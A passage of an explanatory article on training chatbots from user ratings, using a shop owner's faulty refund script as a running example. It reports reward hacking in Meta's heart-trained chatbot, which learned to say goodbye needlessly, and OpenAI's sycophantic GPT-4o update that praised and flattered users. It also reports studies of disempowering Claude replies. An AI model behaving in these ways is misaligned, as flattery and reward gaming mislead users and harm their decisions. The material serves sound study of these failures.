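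The study had only 13 participants, all eBay users reacting to invented scenarios within an hour, so it can't show how people behave weeks later. eBay funded the study, employed two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the outside researchers ran the user tests. The complaints about hidden buttons and vague labels are easy to check by looking at the products. The advice to lock the thumbs is less well supported, since it rests on a few people guessing what a button would do.

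### Other uses of ratings

A late complaint can help even if it never becomes a training reward. Google has specially trained teams review feedback to identify, address and report problems, and the law requires reporting in some cases. Google says it also processes Gemini data, including feedback, to protect people from harm, for example by updating safety classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or replies. Such a classifier probably wouldn't catch a refund script, because nothing in the text looks dangerous.

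Google's reviewers also read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether replies were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones for the models to learn from. This could solve the labelling problem. A reviewer who saw the owner's comment could write a version of the script that asks for approval above a set amount. The model would then have a correct example to imitate, whereas a thumbs-down only makes the whole faulty script less likely. Google doesn't publish what share of rated chats its reviewers handle this way.

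OpenAI writes that the data that API customers choose to share, including feedback, helps it identify usage patterns, measure model quality and plan future evaluations as well as training. Anthropic lists research and the study of user behaviour among its uses of feedback. Neither describes how it chooses which complaints a person reads. None of the three companies mentions sorting complaints by the time between reply and rating, although this sorting made real faults easier to find in the refund example.

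### Ratings of replaced models

When a late rating arrives, the model that gave the advice may no longer be the current one. OpenAI's list of models for its data-sharing programme includes five main versions, dated from August 2025 (GPT-5) to April 2026 (GPT-5.5). They span 259 days, which is about one new version every 65 days.

Suppose that releases come every $g$ days, a conversation happens at a random point between two of them, and harm again takes 60 days on average to surface. The chance that the next model arrives before the harm does is

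$$\frac{1}{g}\int_0^g e^{-u/60}\,du = \frac{60}{g}\left(1-e^{-g/60}\right).$$

This is about 61% at one release every 65 days, and would be 88% at one every 16 days. Both figures may be too high for any one user, since companies often sell several models at the same time and a new one may not replace the last.

A complaint about an old model can still be useful. A reward model scores text regardless of which model wrote it, so it can learn from the old script. A method such as KTO acts directly on the probability of the rated reply, so its benefit depends on whether the new model would still write something similar. If the new model already adds refund limits, making the old script less likely changes little. The company can check by giving the new model the stored conversation up to the faulty reply. If the new reply still lacks the limit, the company can use the conversation to test every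 later model too. At OpenAI's pace, Anthropic's five-year storage period would cover about 28 releases.

Training adds further delay because a company has to stop collecting data some time before each release. None of the three companies publishes its cut-off date for ratings. If the cut-off fell 30 days before each release, and releases came every 65 days, a late rating would arrive on average about 32 days before the next cut-off, and the model would come out 30 days after that. Including the 60 days before the harm surfaced, about four months would pass between the faulty advice and the first model that could have been trained on the rating.

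## Ratings as a training reward at Meta and OpenAI

Meta and OpenAI have each described the results of training a production chatbot on its users' reactions. Meta used heart reactions and compared versions of the chatbot trained with different weights on them. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the training of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days. Users gave all these ratings immediately, but later ratings would probably pass through the same kind of reward model and compete with the same other rewards, so both cases are relevant to what later ratings could achieve in training.

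### Choosing the heart

Han and colleagues wanted to learn from users because annotators follow written guidelines that may not match what users care about. They could have used thumbs ratings, whether a user continued the conversation, or whether the user returned the next day. They chose the heart reaction, which users leave by pressing and holding a reply, partly because it seemed to be associated with lasting satisfaction.

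Their evidence came from new users of the company's chatbot. The team compared users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. After adjusting for differences such as the number of first-day prompts, users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These effects are modest. If half of all new users stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do. People who enjoy the chatbot may also be more likely to leave hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that training on hearts would improve retention. A user can also keep returning for months without learning whether a particular piece of advice was sound.

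About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples for the reward model and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Those 100,000 hearts are roughly what 100 million messages would produce. The nine late ratings in the refund example would be a negligible part of a dataset that size.

The reward model was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, adapted to output a score. The team tested it on 5,000 conversations from after the last training example. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

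### What the reward model missed

The team found that the replies with hearts included encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers that users took to be correct. The trained reward model gave higher scores to warmth and farewells but was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. This is a serious limitation for advice on building agents, because the shop owner's refund script also seemed correct to the person rating it, and a reward model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones is unlikely to detect a missing refund limit.

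The reward model also sometimes penalised valid refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them. The team tried filtering out such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the penalty. An assistant would rarely need to refuse the shop owner's whole request, but it might refuse to give an agent unrestricted access to her payment account. She could easily be annoyed at the time and grateful a month later.

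Hearts are at least an immediate reaction to something on the screen. Han and colleagues warn that signals can be much harder to model when they are very long-term, such as retention, or don't depend on a particular reply. A late rating of an agent would have both problems to some degree. Whether the owner loses money depends on the script, but also on which customers she gets and what she changes afterwards. Two builders could receive identical scripts and leave opposite late ratings, and nothing in the reward model's input would distinguish the two cases.

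Even an immediate reaction may not refer to the reply it is attached to, because a user might be pleased or annoyed by something earlier in the conversation. The team also tested whether single ratings teach a reward model much less than comparisons do. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to the original choice. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on comparisons, so the thumbs format itself has little effect on accuracy. But every label in that experiment came from a direct comparison of replies, which is much more reliable evidence than a builder's guess about which of forty messages caused a loss.

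### Raising the weight on hearts

Next, the team trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B. For each training prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the update moved it towards the one that scored best. The score weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions, but weighted predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. The team then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning real users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts going to each.

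| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is 97 extra hearts per million prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 187. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

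Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because they refer to a reward model's average score, and in the pairwise formula for reward models only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Applied to the averages, that formula suggests that a judge would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time for the drop of 0.25 at the higher weight and about 52% for the smaller drop, so a user might not notice either in a single conversation.

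In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. The clearest side effect was that the model trained at the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye each time. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

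The reward model still predicted live hearts very well. Across ten earlier models, none trained directly for hearts, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. With only ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. For the model that said goodbye too much, the predicted score was 33% above the original model's, and live hearts rose by 28%. Users did leave more hearts for a chatbot that was less helpful by the annotators' standard, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't have prevented the extra goodbyes.

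### Thumbs and clarifying questions

Another Meta team decided against using reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users often give a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but not to an early clarifying question. A reward model trained on thumbs therefore learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. It also learns to reward flattery, because people tend to react at the end of a conversation, when compliments and thanks are common.

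Users tend to leave questions unrated, which matters especially for agents. "Should refunds above a certain amount need your approval?" may be the most useful thing an assistant could have written to the shop owner. A late thumbs-down on the finished script wouldn't make an assistant any more likely to ask this.

Nie and colleagues gave predicted thumbs-up a smaller role. They use it to help rank candidate replies, then train the model to imitate the ones they select. They had seen version 12 overfit to a reward model that relied mainly on trained annotators. By that reward model's scores, version 12 beat its predecessor on 70.7% of real users' prompts but only 43.7% of internal testers' prompts. In a seven-day live test, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that something has gone wrong. This kind of overfitting is therefore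 not limited to user ratings, and comparing results on a second set of prompts makes it easier to detect.

### The added reward in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people got by default in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model's sycophancy included endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

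OpenAI doesn't give the weights or explain what the primary signal measured, but invented numbers can show how changes that seem harmless separately might do this. Suppose the shop owner asks whether her script is ready to launch. A candid reply tells her to add a refund limit first, and a flattering one tells her that it looks great. The primary reward gives the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of $w$, training favours flattery when

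$$0.4 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.2w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.86.$$

At a weight of 0.5, the candid reply still scores higher, so a test of the thumbs reward alone would show no problem. But if another change in the same update halves the candid reply's lead on the primary reward, from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.43 and the flattering reply scores higher at the same thumbs weight of 0.5. Each prompt would have its own threshold, so the model would become more flattering on some topics before others.

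OpenAI is cautious about how much it blames the thumbs reward. It calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that each change may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report more definitely that the teams examining the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much the reward contributed. Meta's experiment is better evidence of the effect of a ratings reward because its models differed only in the weight on hearts.

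Thumbs were also only one way user preferences shaped GPT-4o. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained it on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. This fits Meta's finding that training on heart reactions mostly changed the chatbot's manner.

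### A favourable test and overruled doubts

OpenAI's engineers produced many candidates for the update and tried a handful on live users. A version known internally as HH performed best. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's tests on fixed prompts also looked good. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Staff set up a channel to discuss the problem.

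OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers had to choose between good metrics and the unfavorable impressions of some experienced testers. They released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

The live test was a weak check for flattery because it had the same bias as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people like flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will become more flattering and then do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups. The good result confirmed that training had reached its target, but it couldn't show that the target was wrong. The testers who complained judged the model by a different standard, so their few opinions contained information that the much larger test didn't.

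A/B tests have another weakness that matters for people building software. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that what users ask next depends on how the model has just replied. A model can therefore raise its average score by steering people towards requests it handles well, for example by offering an easy follow-up task. Suppose one version of an assistant asks the shop owner to test what happens when a customer lies, which leads to a frustrating hour of debugging. Another version offers to write a confirmation email and quickly succeeds. Comparing average ratings would favour the version that offered the email, even if both were equally good at every individual task.

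### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Almost immediately, users complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before every conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining.

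On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

Within a few weeks, users' thumbs ratings helped to produce the fault as a training reward, and users' complaints about the released model helped to expose it in about three days. Users who complained explained what was wrong and gave examples that anybody could check, which the thumbs ratings didn't provide. OpenAI doesn't say whether the rate of thumbs-downs rose that weekend. It may not have, since people who enjoyed the praise had no reason to object.

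The speed of correction depended on how visible the fault was. Absurd flattery was easy to recognise in a screenshot, and with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, many soon noticed it. Less obvious harm lasted much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default for months, until GPT-5 arrived in August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, including three people who died. People had written to Altman in March about their extraordinary conversations with the chatbot, which was a warning sign, but many of them were delighted with it and would have rated it highly.

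Tracing a reported oddity to its cause can take months as well. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI's staff looked for verbal habits that might explain it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that they found mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% but didn't think this alarming. Only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit worse did they identify the cause, a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that had unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, with goblins in its data. The reward didn't involve user ratings. Still, staff could count this fault with a word search, which wouldn't work for a complaint about a missing refund limit. The habit also spread to conversations where the Nerdy setting was off, which is some encouragement that lessons can generalise. A lesson about refund limits might spread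 to other agents in the same way, though nobody at OpenAI had intended or predicted how far the goblin habit would spread.

### The plan to weight long-term satisfaction

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That diagnosis fits well with the use of late ratings. The fuller account a few days later focused more on checks before release. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, offer an early-testing phase for volunteers, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

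The most direct follow-up is OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company writes that it has changed how it uses feedback and is working on better measures of lasting usefulness, so that it no longer relies only on whether people liked an answer when they read it. It doesn't explain what these measures are, how long after an answer it applies them, or whether it uses the results in training. The only concrete long-term measure it mentions is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

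For agent-building, whether a user returns to the chat is a poor substitute for a late rating. A builder whose script works may have no reason to come back, while one whose script keeps failing may return every day. OpenAI observes that less time in the product is often a sign of success. Users can also remain satisfied with a model despite a known fault. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and many of them protested, according to Fortune (2026). They had used it for months and knew its reputation for agreeableness. If OpenAI had asked them for a considered verdict, they would presumably have chosen the more agreeable model.

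Other publications from that year describe signals that arrive much sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the router, which decides which model should answer each request. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as when users switch models, which replies they prefer, and measured correctness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that more than 170 mental health specialists helped with an October 2025 update that reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations with people in distress by 65% to 80%. Ratings had missed a serious harm in these conversations, but behaviour improved because specialists could describe a good reply.

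Commercial pressure has meanwhile favoured the quicker signals. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Neither goal rules out asking builders how their projects turned out, but daily use can be measured within a day. A team trying to raise it by the end of the year has little reason to wait two months to hear how a refund script turned out.

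### What other rewards can contain

At Meta, giving hearts a lower weight prevented the worst of the reward hacking. At a weight of 0.1, the team saw no repetitive goodbyes, although the word "bye" still became nearly three times as common. The safety reward did not fully cancel the hearts' bias against refusals, and violations rose by 1.4 percentage points even at the lower weight. For future models, Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a needless goodbye would not be rewarded however many hearts it attracted.

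All of these remedies need some other reward that scores the bad reply lower. In the invented example about flattery, the primary reward scored the candid reply 0.6 higher, so the thumbs needed a weight of 0.86 to overcome it. But if the primary reward gives the same score to the owner's refund script with or without a refund limit, that threshold is zero. Any positive weight on thumbs then favours whichever script users like slightly more, probably the one that sends refunds without asking for approval. Lowering the weight would slow this down but not reverse it. A reward based on trying to obtain an oversized refund from each script would restore the difference in scores, but somebody first has to know that this is worth testing.

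Nor would an ordinary A/B test reveal the problem. Take a seven-day test like those Nie and colleagues run, and suppose that it includes a million conversations like the shop owner's, spread evenly over the week. In the earlier example, a million such conversations eventually produced nine correct late ratings, with harm taking 60 days on average to appear. The share of harms that would surface before the test ended is

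$$1 - \frac{60}{7}\left(1 - e^{-7/60}\right) \approx 5.6\%,$$

so the test would collect about half a late rating, even if every builder who was going to complain did so at once. A new model that halved the number of faulty scripts would reduce this by a quarter of a rating. In Meta's test, with a million prompts for each version, a difference had to reach about 90 reactions before the team could distinguish it from chance.

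## Ratings of half a million Claude conversations

Training on ratings can reduce harm only if people tend to rate harmful conversations worse than harmless ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than half a million conversations that Claude users had rated. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. It covers harm to users' own beliefs, values and choices, not damage done by software. Users gave unusually good ratings to conversations that put them at risk, and ratings fell only where users had recognised that something had gone wrong.

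### Potential and actual harm

The team calls the harm disempowerment, meaning that a person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone having trouble in a relationship. If Claude agrees without question that the partner is manipulative, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If it tells the user to put self-protection above communication, it may displace a value the user really holds. If it drafts a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged, the user may have done something they wouldn't have done alone.

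A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did after the chat. So the team mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They counted harm as *actualised* only when the transcript contained signs of it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as coding help. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On 50 conversations, these grades matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. With only four levels, even random grades would often be within one level of the person's.

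The team ran this process on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that actions had been in about 1 in 5,600. The team found no such signs for value judgements in this sample.

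### Where the ratings turned

To gauge users' opinions, the team used 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The table compares that baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential and of those with signs of actual harm.

| What was distorted | Signs of actual harm | Thumbs-up rate, potential harm | Thumbs-up rate, actual harm |
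|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | User states a new false conviction or acts on one | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | User adopts a value from Claude, then disowns it | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | User acts on Claude's guidance, then regrets it | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The patterns were consistent across subjects, so the high ratings for risky conversations don't just reflect more generous ratings for personal chats than for technical ones. Timing may explain part of the gap, though, because both thumbs-up ratings and disempowerment potential became more common over the period. From June to October 2025 the overall thumbs-up rate averaged about 83%, so a group of conversations drawn mostly from those months would exceed the 79.8% baseline by about three points even if users didn't especially like them. Regretted actions also became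 somewhat more common later in the period, so timing can't explain their low ratings.

The results for beliefs are the best evidence that ratings depend more on whether users recognize harm than on whether it occurred. Some users who adopted false beliefs lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. Most of them still believed what Claude had confirmed, and as a group they rated their conversations above average. Users who sent a message Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition", gave much worse ratings. Similarly, the shop owner had already lost the money, but she had no reason to change her thumbs-up until she read her bank statement.

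Some of this contrast comes from how the team defined actual harm. The team counted action distortion as actualised only if the user expressed regret and connected it to Claude, so it isn't surprising that these users were less satisfied. The signs of belief distortion included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which would naturally go with a thumbs-up. The result for value judgements is also weaker than the one for actions, because the team couldn't find any confirmed examples to check that classifier against. The study does establish that users often express regret through thumbs ratings when they have noticed a harm, traced it to the chat and returned to the conversation.

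In the December sample, about 13,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, but only roughly 270 of them, or 2%, showed that the user had acted and regretted it. The true share with regrets is probably higher, since many people would never go back to tell Claude. But a company training on ratings would mostly see the 98% of conversations that show no such regret.

Suppose that risky conversations without regret get a thumbs-up at rate $u$, those with regret at rate $v$, and conversations in general at rate $b$. The average for all risky conversations falls below the baseline only when the share with regret, $p$, satisfies

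$$p > \frac{u-b}{u-v}.$$

With invented rates of 85%, 40% and 80%, the threshold is 11%. At a regret rate of 2%, risky conversations would still average about 84%, so training on the ratings would encourage more of them. Regret would have to be more than five times as common before training discouraged the behaviour that caused it.

### A thumbs-down on the wrong reply

The ratings with regret are probably the closest thing to late ratings in any large published dataset, but they would be awkward to train on. Sharma and colleagues analysed the part of each conversation that came before the rated message. When that part contains regret, the user must have complained before Claude wrote the message they rated. The thumbs-down may therefore be attached to an apology rather than to the harmful draft many messages earlier.

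A method like KTO would make the apology less likely. A reward model would learn that conversations containing "I regretted it instantly" tend to get bad ratings, but that wouldn't help it recognise a bad draft before anyone has sent it. To teach that, the company would have to find the original draft, cut the transcript off there and attach the later thumbs-down to it. It would have to do the same if the shop owner returned to her old chat, described the missing refunds and rated the answer.

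She might instead scroll up and click thumbs-down under the script. That would attach the label to the right response, but the study's method would miss her regret because nothing before the script mentions a loss. The study mixes any such late ratings with the immediate ratings of risky conversations. The late ratings were too few, or offset by too much praise, to bring the ratings of those conversations below the baseline.

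### What the reward model preferred

The team also tested whether a preference model (or reward model) would discourage the risky behaviour that users seemed to like. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user message that invited a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each prompt without that instruction, and Opus judged which were disempowering. From groups of $N$ replies, the researchers selected the one the preference model scored highest. A larger $N$ gives the preference model more influence, much as longer training would.

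If half the replies to a prompt are disempowering and the preference model is indifferent to that, the reply it ranks highest will be disempowering half the time, whatever the number of replies $N$. A model that always avoids such replies would pick one only when every reply was disempowering, which with four replies happens about $0.5^4$, or 6%, of the time. The team compared the standard preference model with one that always avoided disempowering replies and one that always chose them. The standard model was close to indifferent, and the rate of disempowering replies changed little as $N$ grew.

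In some cases it scored the riskier reply clearly higher. One invented user, hungry and behind on a report, asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies advised eating first and then returning to work. The reply that gave orders scored 0.84, and the one that handed the decision back to the user scored −0.14. If these scores work as they do in the pairwise formula, people would prefer the orders about 73% of the time. It's debatable whether telling a hungry person to eat does any harm, and the team acknowledges that its automated judge sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. The analysis could easily have missed a small preference in either direction.

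The preference model was less favourable to disempowerment than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were. But a reward that neither favours nor penalises a fault can't correct it in a model that already has it, whether the fault is flattery or leaving a refund limit out of an agent.

Anthropic has since found a way to use rated conversations even when the rating is wrong. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a test built from conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons, in which older models had been sycophantic. Researchers gave part of each conversation to a new model as if it had written the earlier replies, then had an automated grader judge what it wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other personal subjects too. The relevant training used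 synthetic relationship scenarios, with another copy of Claude grading the replies, but many other things also changed between the two models. In a test like this, a mistaken thumbs-up is as useful as a thumbs-down, because either one shares the conversation. The shop owner's first thumbs-up could have supplied a test case for refund limits, if someone at the company had known to look for them.

### Ratings without an alternative

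Nobody in the Claude study rated both a risky and a non-risky reply to the same message. People who seek reassurance may give more thumbs-up whatever Claude tells them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, avoided this problem by assigning people at random. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic group rated the replies 9% higher, felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The higher ratings support the view that people are responding to the replies themselves. However, participants answered right after the chat, so the experiment can't show whether they later changed their minds.

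Flattery doesn't always lead to worse decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment across a broad set of decision tasks. Advice from a measurably sycophantic model still improved accuracy on average where there was a correct answer. The model's advice tended to make people's choices more alike, but less so when the model was made more sycophantic. There was also little evidence that users' choice of model pushes AI towards more distorting flattery. So a high rating for a flattering reply doesn't by itself indicate harm, and advice about code may be less vulnerable than advice about a quarrel because people can partly check it.

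### From personal advice to agents

The Claude study would almost certainly have left out the shop owner's conversation. Its screening instructions exclude code generation and debugging, and its definition of action distortion excludes regret about technical failures. Software development made up about 40% of conversations in the December sample but had a rate of disempowerment potential near zero. The low rate doesn't show that coding advice is safe, because the study didn't cover problems like open databases or missing refund limits. It also didn't count harm to anyone other than the user.

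Users probably take longer to recognize harm when it comes through an agent they built. Someone who sends a harsh message to a partner may get an angry answer within minutes and knows exactly which words caused it, while the shop owner waits three weeks and then has to rule out several other explanations. But missing money is harder to explain away than a false belief, so builders who trace a loss to the chat might rate it as harshly as the people who regretted their messages.

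An equivalent study would have to select the conversations this one discarded, in which someone is building software that will act unattended. Researchers could then run the code to find faults instead of relying on the builder's account, which would avoid defining harm by the builder's regret. They would also need the date of every reply and rating, including ratings the user later changed. To supply the missing comparison, they could randomly give some builders a script with an approval step and others a script without one, and test both only with simulated payments.

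Transcripts would still not show most of the consequences. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its research on personal guidance and suggests interviewing people after they receive advice. For agents, interviews after one, three and six months would catch many of the slower failures, but researchers would need other sources, such as incident reports, to learn about harm to outsiders.

Independent researchers could do only part of this under current arrangements. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, three outside groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code, but saw only aggregated results, so they couldn't have run anyone's script. Anthropic would have to do that testing itself. A random sample of that size would also contain very few relevant ratings. If 1% of the conversations were about building agents, and users rated one in a thousand of those,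 researchers would have two or three ratings to study.

Starting from rated conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, works better. If 1% of their 563,612 conversations were about building agents, there would be about 5,600 to study. If half of those contained a fault that testing could find, researchers could measure the difference in thumbs-up rates between faulty and sound code to within about two percentage points, which is enough to tell whether builders' ratings reflect hidden faults. But if only 1% of the 5,600 led to harm, as in the refund example, there would be 56 such conversations, and their thumbs-up rate would be uncertain by about ten points either way. To learn how builders judge advice that has hurt them, researchers would have to contact many who had never rated anything.

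## What users' replies reveal and how noisy they are

Most users never rate a reply, but many send another message after it, and that message often shows what they thought of the reply. If the shop owner's first script crashes, she will probably paste in the error and ask for a fix. Her message is *implicit feedback*, a judgement that a company infers from users' behaviour rather than their ratings. She gives it with no extra effort because she wants the script fixed anyway.

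Researchers have studied users' replies mainly in two public collections of chats. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

### From a message to a label

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduced a labelling scheme that several later studies use. A language model reads a conversation, picks out user messages that react to the previous reply, and sorts them into five kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and how to fix it, pointing out an error without explaining it, asking for clarification, and approval. For example, "Refund the original card, not the newest one" points out an error and how to fix it, while "Now write the confirmation email" would not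 count as feedback. Each label is stored in a dataset with the reply and the conversation before it. A training method like KTO can use approval as a thumbs-up and the other four kinds as a thumbs-down.

The automatic labels contain many errors. Researchers read 223 conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of them approving. Their automatic labeller flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, though the researchers consider many of the false alarms debatable. Models fine-tuned on the approved replies beat their originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons, but the originals were base models with no chat training, so almost any decent set of replies might have helped.

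In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger labeller to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It rated about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a manual check, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. Explicit approval is rare in this sample, as hearts are in Meta's chatbot, but complaints are much more common.

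These proportions depend heavily on the definition of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages. They counted rephrasings and requests for clarification, whereas Peng and colleagues told their labeller to choose "neutral" when strong evidence was lacking. Dissatisfied users can also send neutral messages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users themselves marked the replies that dissatisfied them, which avoids guessing.

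From a larger sample, Peng and colleagues built a training set of 186,000 replies, each with one of four satisfaction levels. Their reward model estimates the probability that satisfaction $y$ exceeds each of the lower three levels, and adds these up:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6 out of 4. Training a small Llama model with this reward raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, so labels from ordinary conversation can improve a model. But the benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and writing. The team had also removed conversations that required running Python code, which would exclude many conversations about building agents.

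Some of these labels may not reflect users' opinions. When a user's message is unclear, the labelling instructions allow the model to judge the assistant's reply instead and give a positive label if the reply is good. If the shop owner wrote "Okay, next question" after receiving a tidy refund script, the model could label her as satisfied because it found no fault with the script either.

### Informative complaints, uneven training results

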